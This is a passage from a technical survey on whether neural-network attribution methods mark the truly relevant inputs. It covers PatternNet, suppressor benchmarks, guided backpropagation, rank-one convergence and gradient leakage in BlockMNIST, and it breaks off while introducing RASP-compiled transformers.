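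For each unit in a network, Kindermans and colleagues estimate the pattern as the covariance of the unit's inputs with its weighted sum, divided by the variance of that sum. In a ReLU unit, the weights need to cancel the distractor only when the unit is on, so the method estimates separate patterns for the inputs that switch the unit on and those that leave it off. PatternNet then runs the same backward pass that computes a gradient, but with the "on" patterns in place of the weights, to show the signal. PatternAttribution instead uses each weight multiplied by its pattern entry, to show how much each part of the signal contributes. On the two-feature example, both return (1, 0).

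They tested the patterns on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows the true signal in such a network, so they used an indirect measure. They subtracted the estimated signal from a unit's input and checked how well a linear function of the remainder could predict the unit's output. If the estimate is good, this prediction should be poor. Estimates based on the weights did reasonably well in the first layer, but in higher layers they were hardly better than random directions. The learned patterns did much better throughout.

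This supports the claim that weights and signals point in different directions in a real network too, but it is weaker evidence that the patterns are correct. Kindermans and colleagues chose the patterns to do well on this measure, although they scored them on new images. The measure also can't rule out the trivial answer that the whole input is signal, which leaves no remainder.

In a second test, they replaced 9 × 9 patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the patches the attribution scored highest. The classifier's confidence fell fastest, by a wide margin, with PatternAttribution. However, the simpler pattern that ignores the ReLU did worse than the plain weights, even though it had easily beaten them on the first measure. The second test is a form of pixel flipping, which gives a method a better score for highlighting the suppressor in the Gaussian model.

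### Benchmarks with suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built the same problem into 8 × 8 pixel images. The signal that separates the two classes sits in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor sits in the upper-left and upper-right corners, so a model can use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. Correlated noise covers the whole image. The correct answer is the set of pixels that contain the signal. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and fitted linear classifiers to them.

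The main score is the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing scores 0.5. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were nearly perfect, the pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, and SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation fell in between. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave the lower-left corner, which contains only signal, much less importance than the upper-right corner, which contains no signal.

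The pattern had a built-in advantage because the correct answer is the set of pixels where the signal pattern is nonzero, and the covariance estimates that pattern directly. The low scores of the other methods mostly confirm that they estimate something else. PatternNet scored well, but its maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain, so they mostly described the dataset.

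Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to non-linear problems. Their 64 × 64-pixel images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. In one task the shapes stay in fixed positions, and a linear model is enough to classify them. In another they move and rotate. In an XOR task both shapes appear, and the class depends on whether their brightness is the same or opposite. A fourth task multiplies the shapes into the background instead of adding them. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, which turns background pixels near a shape into suppressors.

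Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on a linear model and two neural networks, and found that none was best overall. Smoothed backgrounds usually lowered the scores. In the moving-shape and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector beat nearly every method. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved, because a learned pattern doesn't move with the shape.

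Suppressors may not explain all of the drop on smoothed backgrounds. Clark and colleagues adjusted the signal strength until the classifiers were accurate enough, so it often differed between backgrounds. In the moving-shape task, for example, the signal made up 57.5% of the mix with independent noise but 37.5% with smoothed noise. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They fixed the signal at 20% in the XOR task and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method except their own, PatternLocal, got worse.

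PatternLocal first fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then computes the covariance between the features and that linear model's output, giving more weight to training examples near the input. Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate it with two signals u and v and a noise term d:

x₁ = u + d

x₂ = v − d

x₃ = d

The target is positive when u and v have the same sign. The optimal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = uv, and its gradient is (v, u, u − v), so the suppressor x₃ gets a non-zero gradient score almost everywhere. The derived PatternLocal score for x₃ is exactly zero.

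The derivation assumes that focusing on nearby examples leaves the covariances between features unchanged, which holds only if the neighbourhood covers most of the data. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the features within it become nearly uncorrelated, and PatternLocal's scores approach the gradient. When the Gaussian neighbourhood and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, with u = 2 and v = 1, the score of x₃ is about 18% of the largest score under PatternLocal and 50% under the gradient. PatternLocal therefore reduces the problem in this case but doesn't remove it.

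PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks in XAI-TRIS, but edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved over smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method by comparing its maps with the correct answer on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while LIME had one. A user with real data has no correct answer to tune against.

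The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. One score measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower is better. Over the whole map, PatternLocal scored 0.166 and integrated gradients 0.101. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.102. Even then, PatternLocal placed 83% of the importance outside the lesions, against 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied widely between images. Their claim that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" overstates these results.

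### What "important" means

All these benchmarks count importance given to a suppressor as an error. Haufe and colleagues defend this with a requirement they call the statistical association property, which says that a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature is associated with the target. They argue that people already read explanations this way. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease, or may know that it isn't and reject a model that works properly.

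The opposing view is that an attribution to x₂ accurately describes the model, because the model does use x₂. Wilming and colleagues accept that such information can help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to find and remove unused features. The pattern would mislead that developer in the Gaussian example, because it gives x₂ a score of zero even though removing x₂ would cut the accuracy from 97% to 87%.

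No attribution method can satisfy both the association property and an axiom from "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", the paper that introduced integrated gradients. The axiom requires that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score. For the model x₁ − x₂, the input (1, 1) gives 0 and the baseline (1, 0) gives 1, so the axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂, which the association property forbids.

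Haufe and colleagues question whether a model that cancels noise perfectly "uses" the suppressor, since its output doesn't vary with the noise. They add that intervening on the suppressor would not change the output. This is true if the change also reaches x₁, as it would if someone altered the noise source, but editing only x₂ in the input does change the output.

Writing out the questions separately resolves much of the dispute. The answers below are for the Gaussian data, first for the optimal classifier and then for the model that ignores x₂.

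| Question | Optimal classifier | f(x) = x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone edits x₂ alone? | Yes | No |
| Does the output vary with x₂ across the data? | No | Yes |
| Is x₂ associated with the target? | No | No |

The gradient answers the first question and the pattern answers the second. The pattern also answers the third when the model is optimal, but neither answers it for every model. In the medical example, the first question is whether two patients with the same marker reading but different sexes get different results, and the second is whether men and women get different results on average. A regulator checking for discrimination could reasonably ask either. Kindermans and colleagues say that the function, the signal and the attribution complement each other, which fits poorly with their complaint that gradient methods fail to give "the theoretically correct explanation"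 of a linear model.

The association property is also a problem for non-linear targets. If the target is the XOR of two fair coin flips, each flip alone is independent of the target, just as a suppressor is. The property would then forbid giving importance to either flip, although together they determine the target. The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same problem, because each shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes' pixels as important and describe this as equivalent to the association requirement, but the two are not equivalent if pixels are considered one at a time.

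One could relax the requirement and accept any feature that is associated with the target once the other features are known, but this doesn't help much, because every suppressor in this section would then pass along with the coin flips. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how the data were generated, which is possible with a synthetic benchmark but much harder with hospital records.

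## A random convolutional network and guided backpropagation

Some attribution methods differ from the gradient only in how they treat ReLUs, so a linear model can't test them. The best known is guided backpropagation, which produces clean outlines where the gradient produces a speckled image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, derived its output for a small convolutional network with random weights.

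To compute a gradient, a program starts from one logit (the network's raw score for one class) and works back towards the image. At each ReLU it has two numbers, the input y from the forward pass and the gradient R arriving from the layers above. The methods differ in when they pass R on.

| Method | Passes R on if | y = 2, R = 3 | y = 2, R = −3 | y = −2, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (the plain gradient) | y > 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
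| DeconvNet | R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three methods, only the saliency map follows the chain rule. The methods differ in how they treat ReLUs, so on a linear model, which has none, all three return the weights.

### Why the photograph comes back

The network has three layers, counting the input. It cuts the image into overlapping patches yⱼ, applies N filters wᵢ to each patch, passes the results through ReLUs, and adds them up with a second set of weights V:

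f(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·yⱼ)

Nie and colleagues draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation c. In the backward pass, each method assigns patch j a weighted sum of filters, then adds the patches where they overlap. The gradient uses the filters that fire on the patch, each multiplied by its upper weight Vᵢⱼ. Guided backpropagation uses only the firing filters whose upper weight is positive.

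Each filter has a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The filter fires exactly when the part along the patch is positive. Among the firing filters, the parts at right angles point every way equally often and average to zero, while the parts along the patch are all positive and average c√(2/π), or about 0.8c. Hence

average of the firing filters = c√(2/π) × yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

where ‖yⱼ‖ is the length of the patch vector. The average of many random filters is a copy of the patch, up to scale.

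Guided backpropagation preserves this copy because it multiplies the filters by positive numbers only. The upper weights are independent of the filters, so on average they only rescale the result. In the true gradient, half the upper weights are negative, so the copies cancel and leave a sum of many random vectors, which looks like Gaussian noise. This noise is correct for this network, because its sensitivity to each pixel depends on random numbers.

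The same reasoning explains why the gradient marked edges in the one-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed. Every upper weight in that network was 1, so there were no mixed signs to scramble the pattern.

DeconvNet also drops the negative upper weights, but it includes filters that did not fire. The components of these filters along the patch are negative and cancel the positive components of the filters that fired. The image doesn't appear in DeconvNet's formula for this network, so every image gets the same map.

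Adding max-pooling makes the photograph reappear in DeconvNet maps. A pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small window, and only the position of that activation receives a gradient on the backward pass. The filter has usually fired there, so pooling restores most of the condition that DeconvNet leaves out. The match with guided backpropagation is imperfect, because a window where nothing fired still passes a gradient to one position, and a filter that did fire receives none if a neighbouring activation is larger. Nie and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a reason for the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

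### The patch or only its direction

The theorem says that guided backpropagation returns approximately x, the image itself. Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof, without saying what it was. Even the corrected proof gives something weaker than x until they add an assumption. Each patch contributes yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, which is its direction without its length, so the value at pixel q is proportional to

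x_q × (sum of 1/‖yⱼ‖ over the patches that contain q)

This is proportional to x only if all patches have the same length, as Nie and colleagues assume, and if one ignores the border. Photographs don't satisfy the assumption. For a one-dimensional signal that continues unchanged beyond both ends, and patches of three pixels, the formula gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
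| Signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Map | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.27 | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The dark and bright stretches come out the same, and only the step between them stands out. If pixel values are centred on zero, dark and bright areas still differ in sign. The method therefore recovers local structure but loses much of the brightness, which leaves something like an outline drawing. The main conclusion holds despite the missing lengths, because the map still comes from the image and not from anything the network has learned.

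### How many filters it takes

With finitely many filters, the average is only approximate. For patches of p numbers and an error of ε, Nie and colleagues need roughly p/ε² filters, ignoring slowly growing factors. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has p = 27, so an error of 0.1 requires on the order of a thousand filters.

This is an upper bound, and the experiments needed far fewer filters. Guided backpropagation on a random network with 256 filters of size 7 × 7 × 3 produced a recognisable tabby cat, while the other two methods produced noise. Adding max-pooling made the cat visible under DeconvNet too.

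In a fully connected network the whole image is a single patch, so p is very large. With 4,096 hidden units, all three methods returned noise. Nie and colleagues then shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, but the result was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The bound alone doesn't predict this, since the ratio of p to hidden units, 12,288/70,000, is much smaller than the convolutional network's ratio of p to filters, 147/64. Overlap probably helps the convolutional network, because with 7 × 7 patches taken every two pixels, each pixel gets an average of about twelve estimates.

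### Trained networks

The argument changes little for deeper networks, as long as the weights are random. Nie and colleagues show that the signal passed back to the first layer is still approximately Gaussian with mean zero, so it can take the place of V. In a random VGG-16, both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced fine details of the photograph.

Training does change the maps, because trained filters no longer point in every direction, so some patches activate none of them and disappear from the map. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, for example, and later layers discard more of the background. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. It is compatible with Yona and Greenfeld's experiment, in which guided backpropagation highlighted only the photograph that a network had learned to name, because a map can depend on what the filters let through and still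 reveal little about a particular decision.

To test that last point, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. In both random and trained VGG-16 networks, the gradient maps for the two classes were much further apart than the maps from guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also made a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a panda so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps.

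Their explanation for the trained case is less convincing than the experiments. They compare the weights feeding two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, find that the histograms are nearly identical, and infer that the two units have nearly the same map. But two long vectors drawn independently from the same distribution also have nearly identical histograms. For the maps to be nearly the same, the weights would have to match position by position, or the backward ReLUs would have to remove the effect of their differences, and histograms can't show whether either happens.

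Adebayo and colleagues reported the best-known result on trained networks. As they randomised Inception v3 from the output down, the guided backpropagation map did not change at any stage. The theory of Nie and colleagues predicts some change, since a fully random network should bring back the background that a trained one filters out. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own test on VGG-16, randomising the last layer still left the map unchanged. The finding therefore holds for the upper layers, which turn features into a decision, but the published pictures overstate how little the map depends on the lower ones.

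### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in methods that don't use guided backpropagation's rule, and they give a different derivation. Their main case is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions. If unit j has some relevance to hand down, unit i in the layer below gets the share

(wᵢⱼhᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ (wₖⱼhₖ)⁺

where h is a unit's activation and the raised plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. The shares between two layers form a matrix without negative entries. The whole backward pass multiplies these matrices together and applies the product to a vector that selects the class.

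Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix has columns (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and another starts with all of it on the second, (0, 1). After one layer, the relevance vectors are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the choice of class barely affects the result.

This happens because each new column is a mixture of the old columns with no negative amounts, so it must lie between them, and the range of directions narrows with every layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices tends to a matrix of rank one, provided the matrices settle towards a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix can be written cγᵀ, and for any starting vector v

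(cγᵀ)v = (γ·v)c

The direction c is always the same. The upper layers affect only the number γ·v, and rescaling the map for display removes that number's magnitude but keeps its sign.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with matrices shaped like those of VGG-16, products of random non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, to machine precision, after seven multiplications. Convolutions with small filters converge more slowly because relevance spreads only between neighbouring locations in each layer.

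Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, propagated both back, and compared their directions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the modified methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. With the positive-only rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in a six-layer network.

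They also compared maps for different classes on intact networks, where Binder and colleagues' objection about the lower layers that randomisation leaves unchanged does not apply. In a trained VGG-16, the positive-only rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the others. This is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the failure.

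### PatternNet in a deep network

PatternNet is a harder case, because Kindermans and colleagues designed it to give the right answer on linear models, and there it does. Its patterns can contain negative entries, so the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply. Sixt and colleagues instead look at how it computes a pattern a from a unit's weights w and the covariance matrix C of the unit's inputs:

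a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

Multiplying a vector by C stretches it most in the direction in which the inputs vary most. Power iteration, a standard way to find that direction, repeats this multiplication. PatternNet performs one step of it for every unit.

If two uncorrelated inputs have variances 9 and 1, and two units have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), the weights are at right angles but the patterns, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), are only about 13 degrees apart. A deep network repeats this narrowing at every layer, and the backward pass soon has only one direction left. In nearly all of VGG-16's pattern matrices, the largest singular value (the most the matrix stretches any vector) was more than six times the second largest.

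Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that converging on one direction may be desirable if the aim is to recover the signal in the data. This is correct for the linear model, which has one target and one signal. But a classifier with a thousand classes needs more than one direction, so a map that converges on the same direction for all of them can't explain why the network chose "cat". The linear test was sound within its limits, but it had only one output and one layer, so it couldn't show what happens when patterns are multiplied together.

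For PatternAttribution, they could not prove convergence. They observed it, at a slower rate, using a single set of patterns.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, try to explain both guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule with one theory. They measure alignment, the cosine similarity between a map and the image. Both rules delete terms from the gradient in a way that brings it closer to the activations of the layer it has reached. Zheng et al. call any such rule a negative filtering rule.

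Their first theorem extends the result for the random network. The weights need not be Gaussian as long as their directions are spread evenly, which is all that the averaging argument uses. Their second theorem concerns depth. Suppose the filters have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and the relevance arriving at each one is proportional to its activation, wᵢ·x. The backward pass then returns

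Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)wᵢ, summed over the filters that fire

which, up to scale, is the closest approximation to x that those filters can build. Good alignment in one layer therefore improves alignment in the layer below, and randomising the upper weights does not break the chain.

On VGG-16, alignment rose steadily as Zheng and colleagues switched more layers from the ordinary gradient to a filtering rule. Alignment was higher with random weights than with trained ones, as both Zheng's and Nie's groups would expect. Weights spread evenly over a ring did about as well as Gaussian weights, while weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 did worse and distorted the colours.

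Zheng and colleagues ran another experiment to separate their account from the rank-one argument. They deleted most of the weights instead of randomising upper layers, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against rank-one convergence, which they think predicts no change. The evidence does not seem decisive, since Sixt and colleagues say that convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, and deleting nearly all the inputs above them can switch off whole regions of the image.

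Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the information a network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each pixel. This is partly right for a trained network, because the maps leave out patches that the filters discard. But a map that is nearly the same for every class shows only what information was available for the decision, and a random network returns the photograph even though it has learned no decision to explain.

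All three accounts trace the problem to discarding negative values in the backward pass. Without those values, differences between upper-layer weights can't cancel anything, and the map depends mostly on which lower filters fired. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation* (2020) reached the same conclusion through ablation experiments, in which maps lost their sensitivity to both the class and the weights when only positive information was passed back. PatternNet is the exception, since it keeps negative values and loses sensitivity to the class through the covariance of the data.

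## A one-hidden-layer network whose gradients mark the wrong part of the input

The plain gradient changes with the class and the weights, which guided backpropagation hardly does, but that doesn't show that its largest entries mark the features most relevant to the prediction. Most people who read a gradient map assume they do. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, stated this assumption precisely enough to test: input features with larger gradient magnitudes are more relevant to the model's prediction than those with smaller ones.

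Testing it requires knowing which part of each image is relevant. Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the pattern to zero almost never changed the predicted class. A correct map should therefore mark the digit and leave the pattern blank.

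With ordinary training, the gradients of a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a fully connected network marked both blocks. Shah and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, altering each training image slightly to make the network fail and then training on the altered image. The gradients of these networks marked only the digit.

They proposed that the gradient for an image marks where the signal is in that image and also where it is in other images, and called this feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images that all had the digit on top. The leakage disappeared, even without adversarial training. Although convolutional, these networks treated top and bottom differently, scoring only about 55% when the digit was at the bottom. Randomness left over from before training is an unlikely cause of the leakage, because the gradients before and after training were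 uncorrelated on four standard image datasets.

### The theorem

For a proof, Shah and colleagues simplified the data. An input consists of d blocks, and the signal sits in one block j, chosen at random from the first half:

x = [ηg₁, ηg₂, …, yu + ηgⱼ, …, ηg_d]

The class y is 1 or −1, u is a fixed vector of length 1, each g is a random vector of length at most 1, and η sets the amount of noise. Blocks in the second half never carry the signal. Shah and colleagues compare these blocks to the square pattern, but an empty block in the first half is a closer match because the pattern always sits where a digit could have been.

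The network has one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. Chizat and Bach had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier. The margin of an input is the network's output multiplied by the class, so it is positive when the classification is right. A max-margin classifier maximizes the smallest margin in the data for weights of a fixed size.

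By the theorem, if η < 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, at every input, has the same non-zero length in each block of the first half and is zero in each block of the second half. The gradient thus correctly leaves out the blocks that never matter, but does not show which candidate block holds the signal in a given input.

These are strong assumptions. With ten blocks, the noise in a block must be less than a hundredth the size of the signal. The theorem also assumes convergence, and it shows that one such classifier exists without ruling out others. An experiment partly addresses these limitations. Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on ten one-number blocks without noise, and its gradient was equally large at all five candidates. A linear model gave the same map, though this was unavoidable because its gradient is the same for every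 input.

### Four blocks

With four one-number blocks and no noise, the signal is 1 or −1 in block 1 or block 2, and everything else is zero. Up to scale, the classifier from the theorem is

F(x) = ReLU(1 + x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

It treats the two candidate blocks symmetrically, because it uses only their sum. A second classifier has separate units for each block:

G(x) = ReLU(3x₁ − 1) − ReLU(−3x₁ − 1) + ReLU(3x₂ − 1) − ReLU(−3x₂ − 1)

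| Input | Output of F and G | Gradient of F | Gradient times input for F | Gradient of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, −1, 0, 0) | −2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0 |

(At each input, one ReLU in F receives exactly zero. The table gives it a slope of zero; a slope of one would double F's gradient to 2, 2, 0, 0.)

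The two classifiers agree on every input in the dataset, but only G's gradient identifies the block with the signal. F's gradient still describes F correctly, because at (1, 0, 0, 0) raising either x₁ or x₂ by 0.5 increases the output from 2 to 2.5. But block 1 alone produced the output of 2, since x₂ is already zero and setting x₁ to zero reduces the output to 0.

The assumption that Shah and colleagues tested is therefore true almost by definition if "relevant" means that a small change to the feature would affect the output, and false if it means that the feature produced this output. They concede that the leak seems natural in hindsight, but they object that people use attributions to find the part of a particular image behind the prediction, and would take a marked pattern to be important.

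### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input corrects the map of F because the input is zero in an empty block. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also corrects it, giving (2, 0, 0, 0) for the first input.

The repair depends on how the data represent the absence of a signal. Suppose an empty candidate block holds 2, and the signal raises it to 3 or lowers it to 1. Shifting F to match leaves its gradient at (1, 1, 0, 0). At the input (1, 2, 0, 0), gradient times input gives (1, 2, 0, 0), so the empty block scores twice as high as the block with the signal. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros makes the same error. With the baseline (2, 2, 0, 0), it gives the correct attribution, (−2, 0, 0, 0).

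Ordinary MNIST digits have a black background, and *Null importance* (2026) reports that gradient times input gives clearer maps there because it scales down pixels near zero. The lines of the BlockMNIST pattern are not zero, so they keep their scores. Shah and colleagues tried integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion on the ordinarily trained networks, and all five marked the pattern. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) found the same leak with integrated gradients. A baseline with the pattern in both blocks would force the pattern's scores to zero, but there is no such obvious baseline for photographs.

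The occlusion result suggests that real networks are messier than F. Occlusion directly measures changes in the output, so the output must depend somewhat on the pattern, even though blanking the whole pattern almost never changes the class.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat leakage as a fault in the network, which they think relies on the pattern. They edited the network's weights using a single cleaned image. Leakage fell from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy went from 99.17% to 99.03%. The leakage score, which the 2024 paper introduced, is the Euclidean length of the integrated-gradients scores in the pattern's block. Because this length is computed from squares, positive and negative scores that cancel still count as leakage, even if deleting the block would leave the output unchanged. The leakage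 score therefore can't show whether the network relies on the pattern. The zeroing test is better evidence that the network's decisions mostly don't depend on it.

### Why training spreads the gradient

F's larger margin is a reason to expect ordinary training to favor it over G. If each hidden unit's weights have length 1 and the output is an average over the units, the margin on the four inputs is 0.29 for F and 0.08 for G. Units shared across all candidate blocks produce a larger margin from the same amount of weight.

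*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) proves that gradient descent produces similar averaging in networks of finite width after finitely many steps. The data form several clusters per class, with the cluster centres at right angles to each other. Each hidden unit's weights approach an average of the centres in one class. When the network was trained on cluster labels instead of class labels, each unit learned a single centre. The proof needs very small initial weights and an input dimension that grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. The proof doesn't quite cover the block data, where the two classes lie at opposite ends of the same directions. But the effect also appeared in the last layers of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with its ten classes merged into two.

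Averaging makes a network easier to attack. With five candidate blocks, shifting each block by 0.2 against the signal brings F's output to zero, because the five shifts add up. The corresponding version of G does not respond to values below ⅓ in an empty block, and its output reaches zero only when the shift is 0.4. In the ten-block experiment, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network against shifts of up to 0.35, and its gradient then marked only the block with the signal.

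They could not derive what adversarial training converges to, but conjectured that it is G. They state the conjecture for shifts close to 0.5. This seems too large because, with five candidates, G fails at a shift of 0.4, while a version of G with higher thresholds would not.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (October 2026), Lunk, Garreau and colleagues prove a theorem that supports the general idea for a close variant of adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the number of units grow, and the attack size and the penalty on the weights shrink together, the solutions approach a particular classifier. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, it minimises the average sum of absolute gradient entries plus a term for complexity. In the direction an attacker would push, F's slopes at (1, 0, 0, 0) are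 2 and 2, and G's are 3 and 0, so the gradient term favours G. The conjecture remains open because the complexity term favours F, and because the theorem requires data that fill a whole region of the input space, which the block data don't.

Sparse gradients may not fully explain the BlockMNIST results either. The theorem predicts sparsity for attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. When Lunk and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, training did not increase Hoyer sparsity, one of their two sparsity measures. Yet Shah and colleagues used this second kind of attack in their main BlockMNIST experiment, and the pattern still disappeared from the maps.

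Some methods of making a network more robust leave most of the leakage in place. In 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, training against multi-step attacks lowered the leakage score from 3.657 to 2.313, but training against single-step attacks lowered it only to 3.324. Directly penalising large gradients raised accuracy under one strong attack from 0% to 21%, but leakage was still 3.461.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measures tolerance to noise instead of using attribution scores. It adds a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor, then puts noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the gap was much wider for an adversarially trained network. So adversarial training changes what the network responds to, as well as how its maps look.

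### Removing pixels from photographs

In real photographs nobody knows which pixels hold the signal, so Shah and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients in a trained network. They then made two datasets, one keeping only the top k% of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero. They trained a new network of the same design on each dataset and compared test accuracy. If large gradients mark the useful pixels, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate. With a random ranking, the two accuracies would be about equal.

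For ordinary fully connected networks, the top pixels gave higher accuracy than the bottom pixels on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but on Fashion MNIST the ranking was mostly no better than random. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom pixels gave higher accuracy whenever k was below about 40%. Adversarially trained networks produced much better rankings on all four datasets. For one such network trained on SVHN, the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 percentage points more accuracy than the bottom 5%. For three other convolutional designs, with k at 20%, the difference was about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

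These results contradict the assumption for several ordinary networks, but they don't show that leakage is the cause. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the new networks may learn different features from the original one. They retrained because a network that has never seen mostly blank images may fail on them no matter which pixels remain. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent, and fully connected networks passed whether or not they were trained adversarially.

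The positions of the kept pixels can also reveal the class. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that standard deletion tests leak information through the shape of the removed region, and adds a test designed to reduce the leakage. This could happen here too, because the top pixels of adversarially trained networks often trace the object's shape, and a new network could learn to classify images by that outline. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but a network may still be able to tell the kept pixels from the noise.

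## Transformers compiled from programs

Attribution methods score input features, whereas circuit-discovery methods try to identify the network components that carry out a task and the connections between them. Researchers can check these methods on a transformer compiled from a program, where the correct components and connections are already known.

### A language for transformers

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond roughly to the layers of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence with one value per token. The two built-in variables, `tokens` and `indices`, hold the input symbols and their positions. An elementwise instruction changes each value separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. A "select" instruction compares positions in pairs and marks which positions each one reads from. An "aggregate"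 instruction then averages a variable over the marked positions. Together, a select and an aggregate correspond to one attention head.

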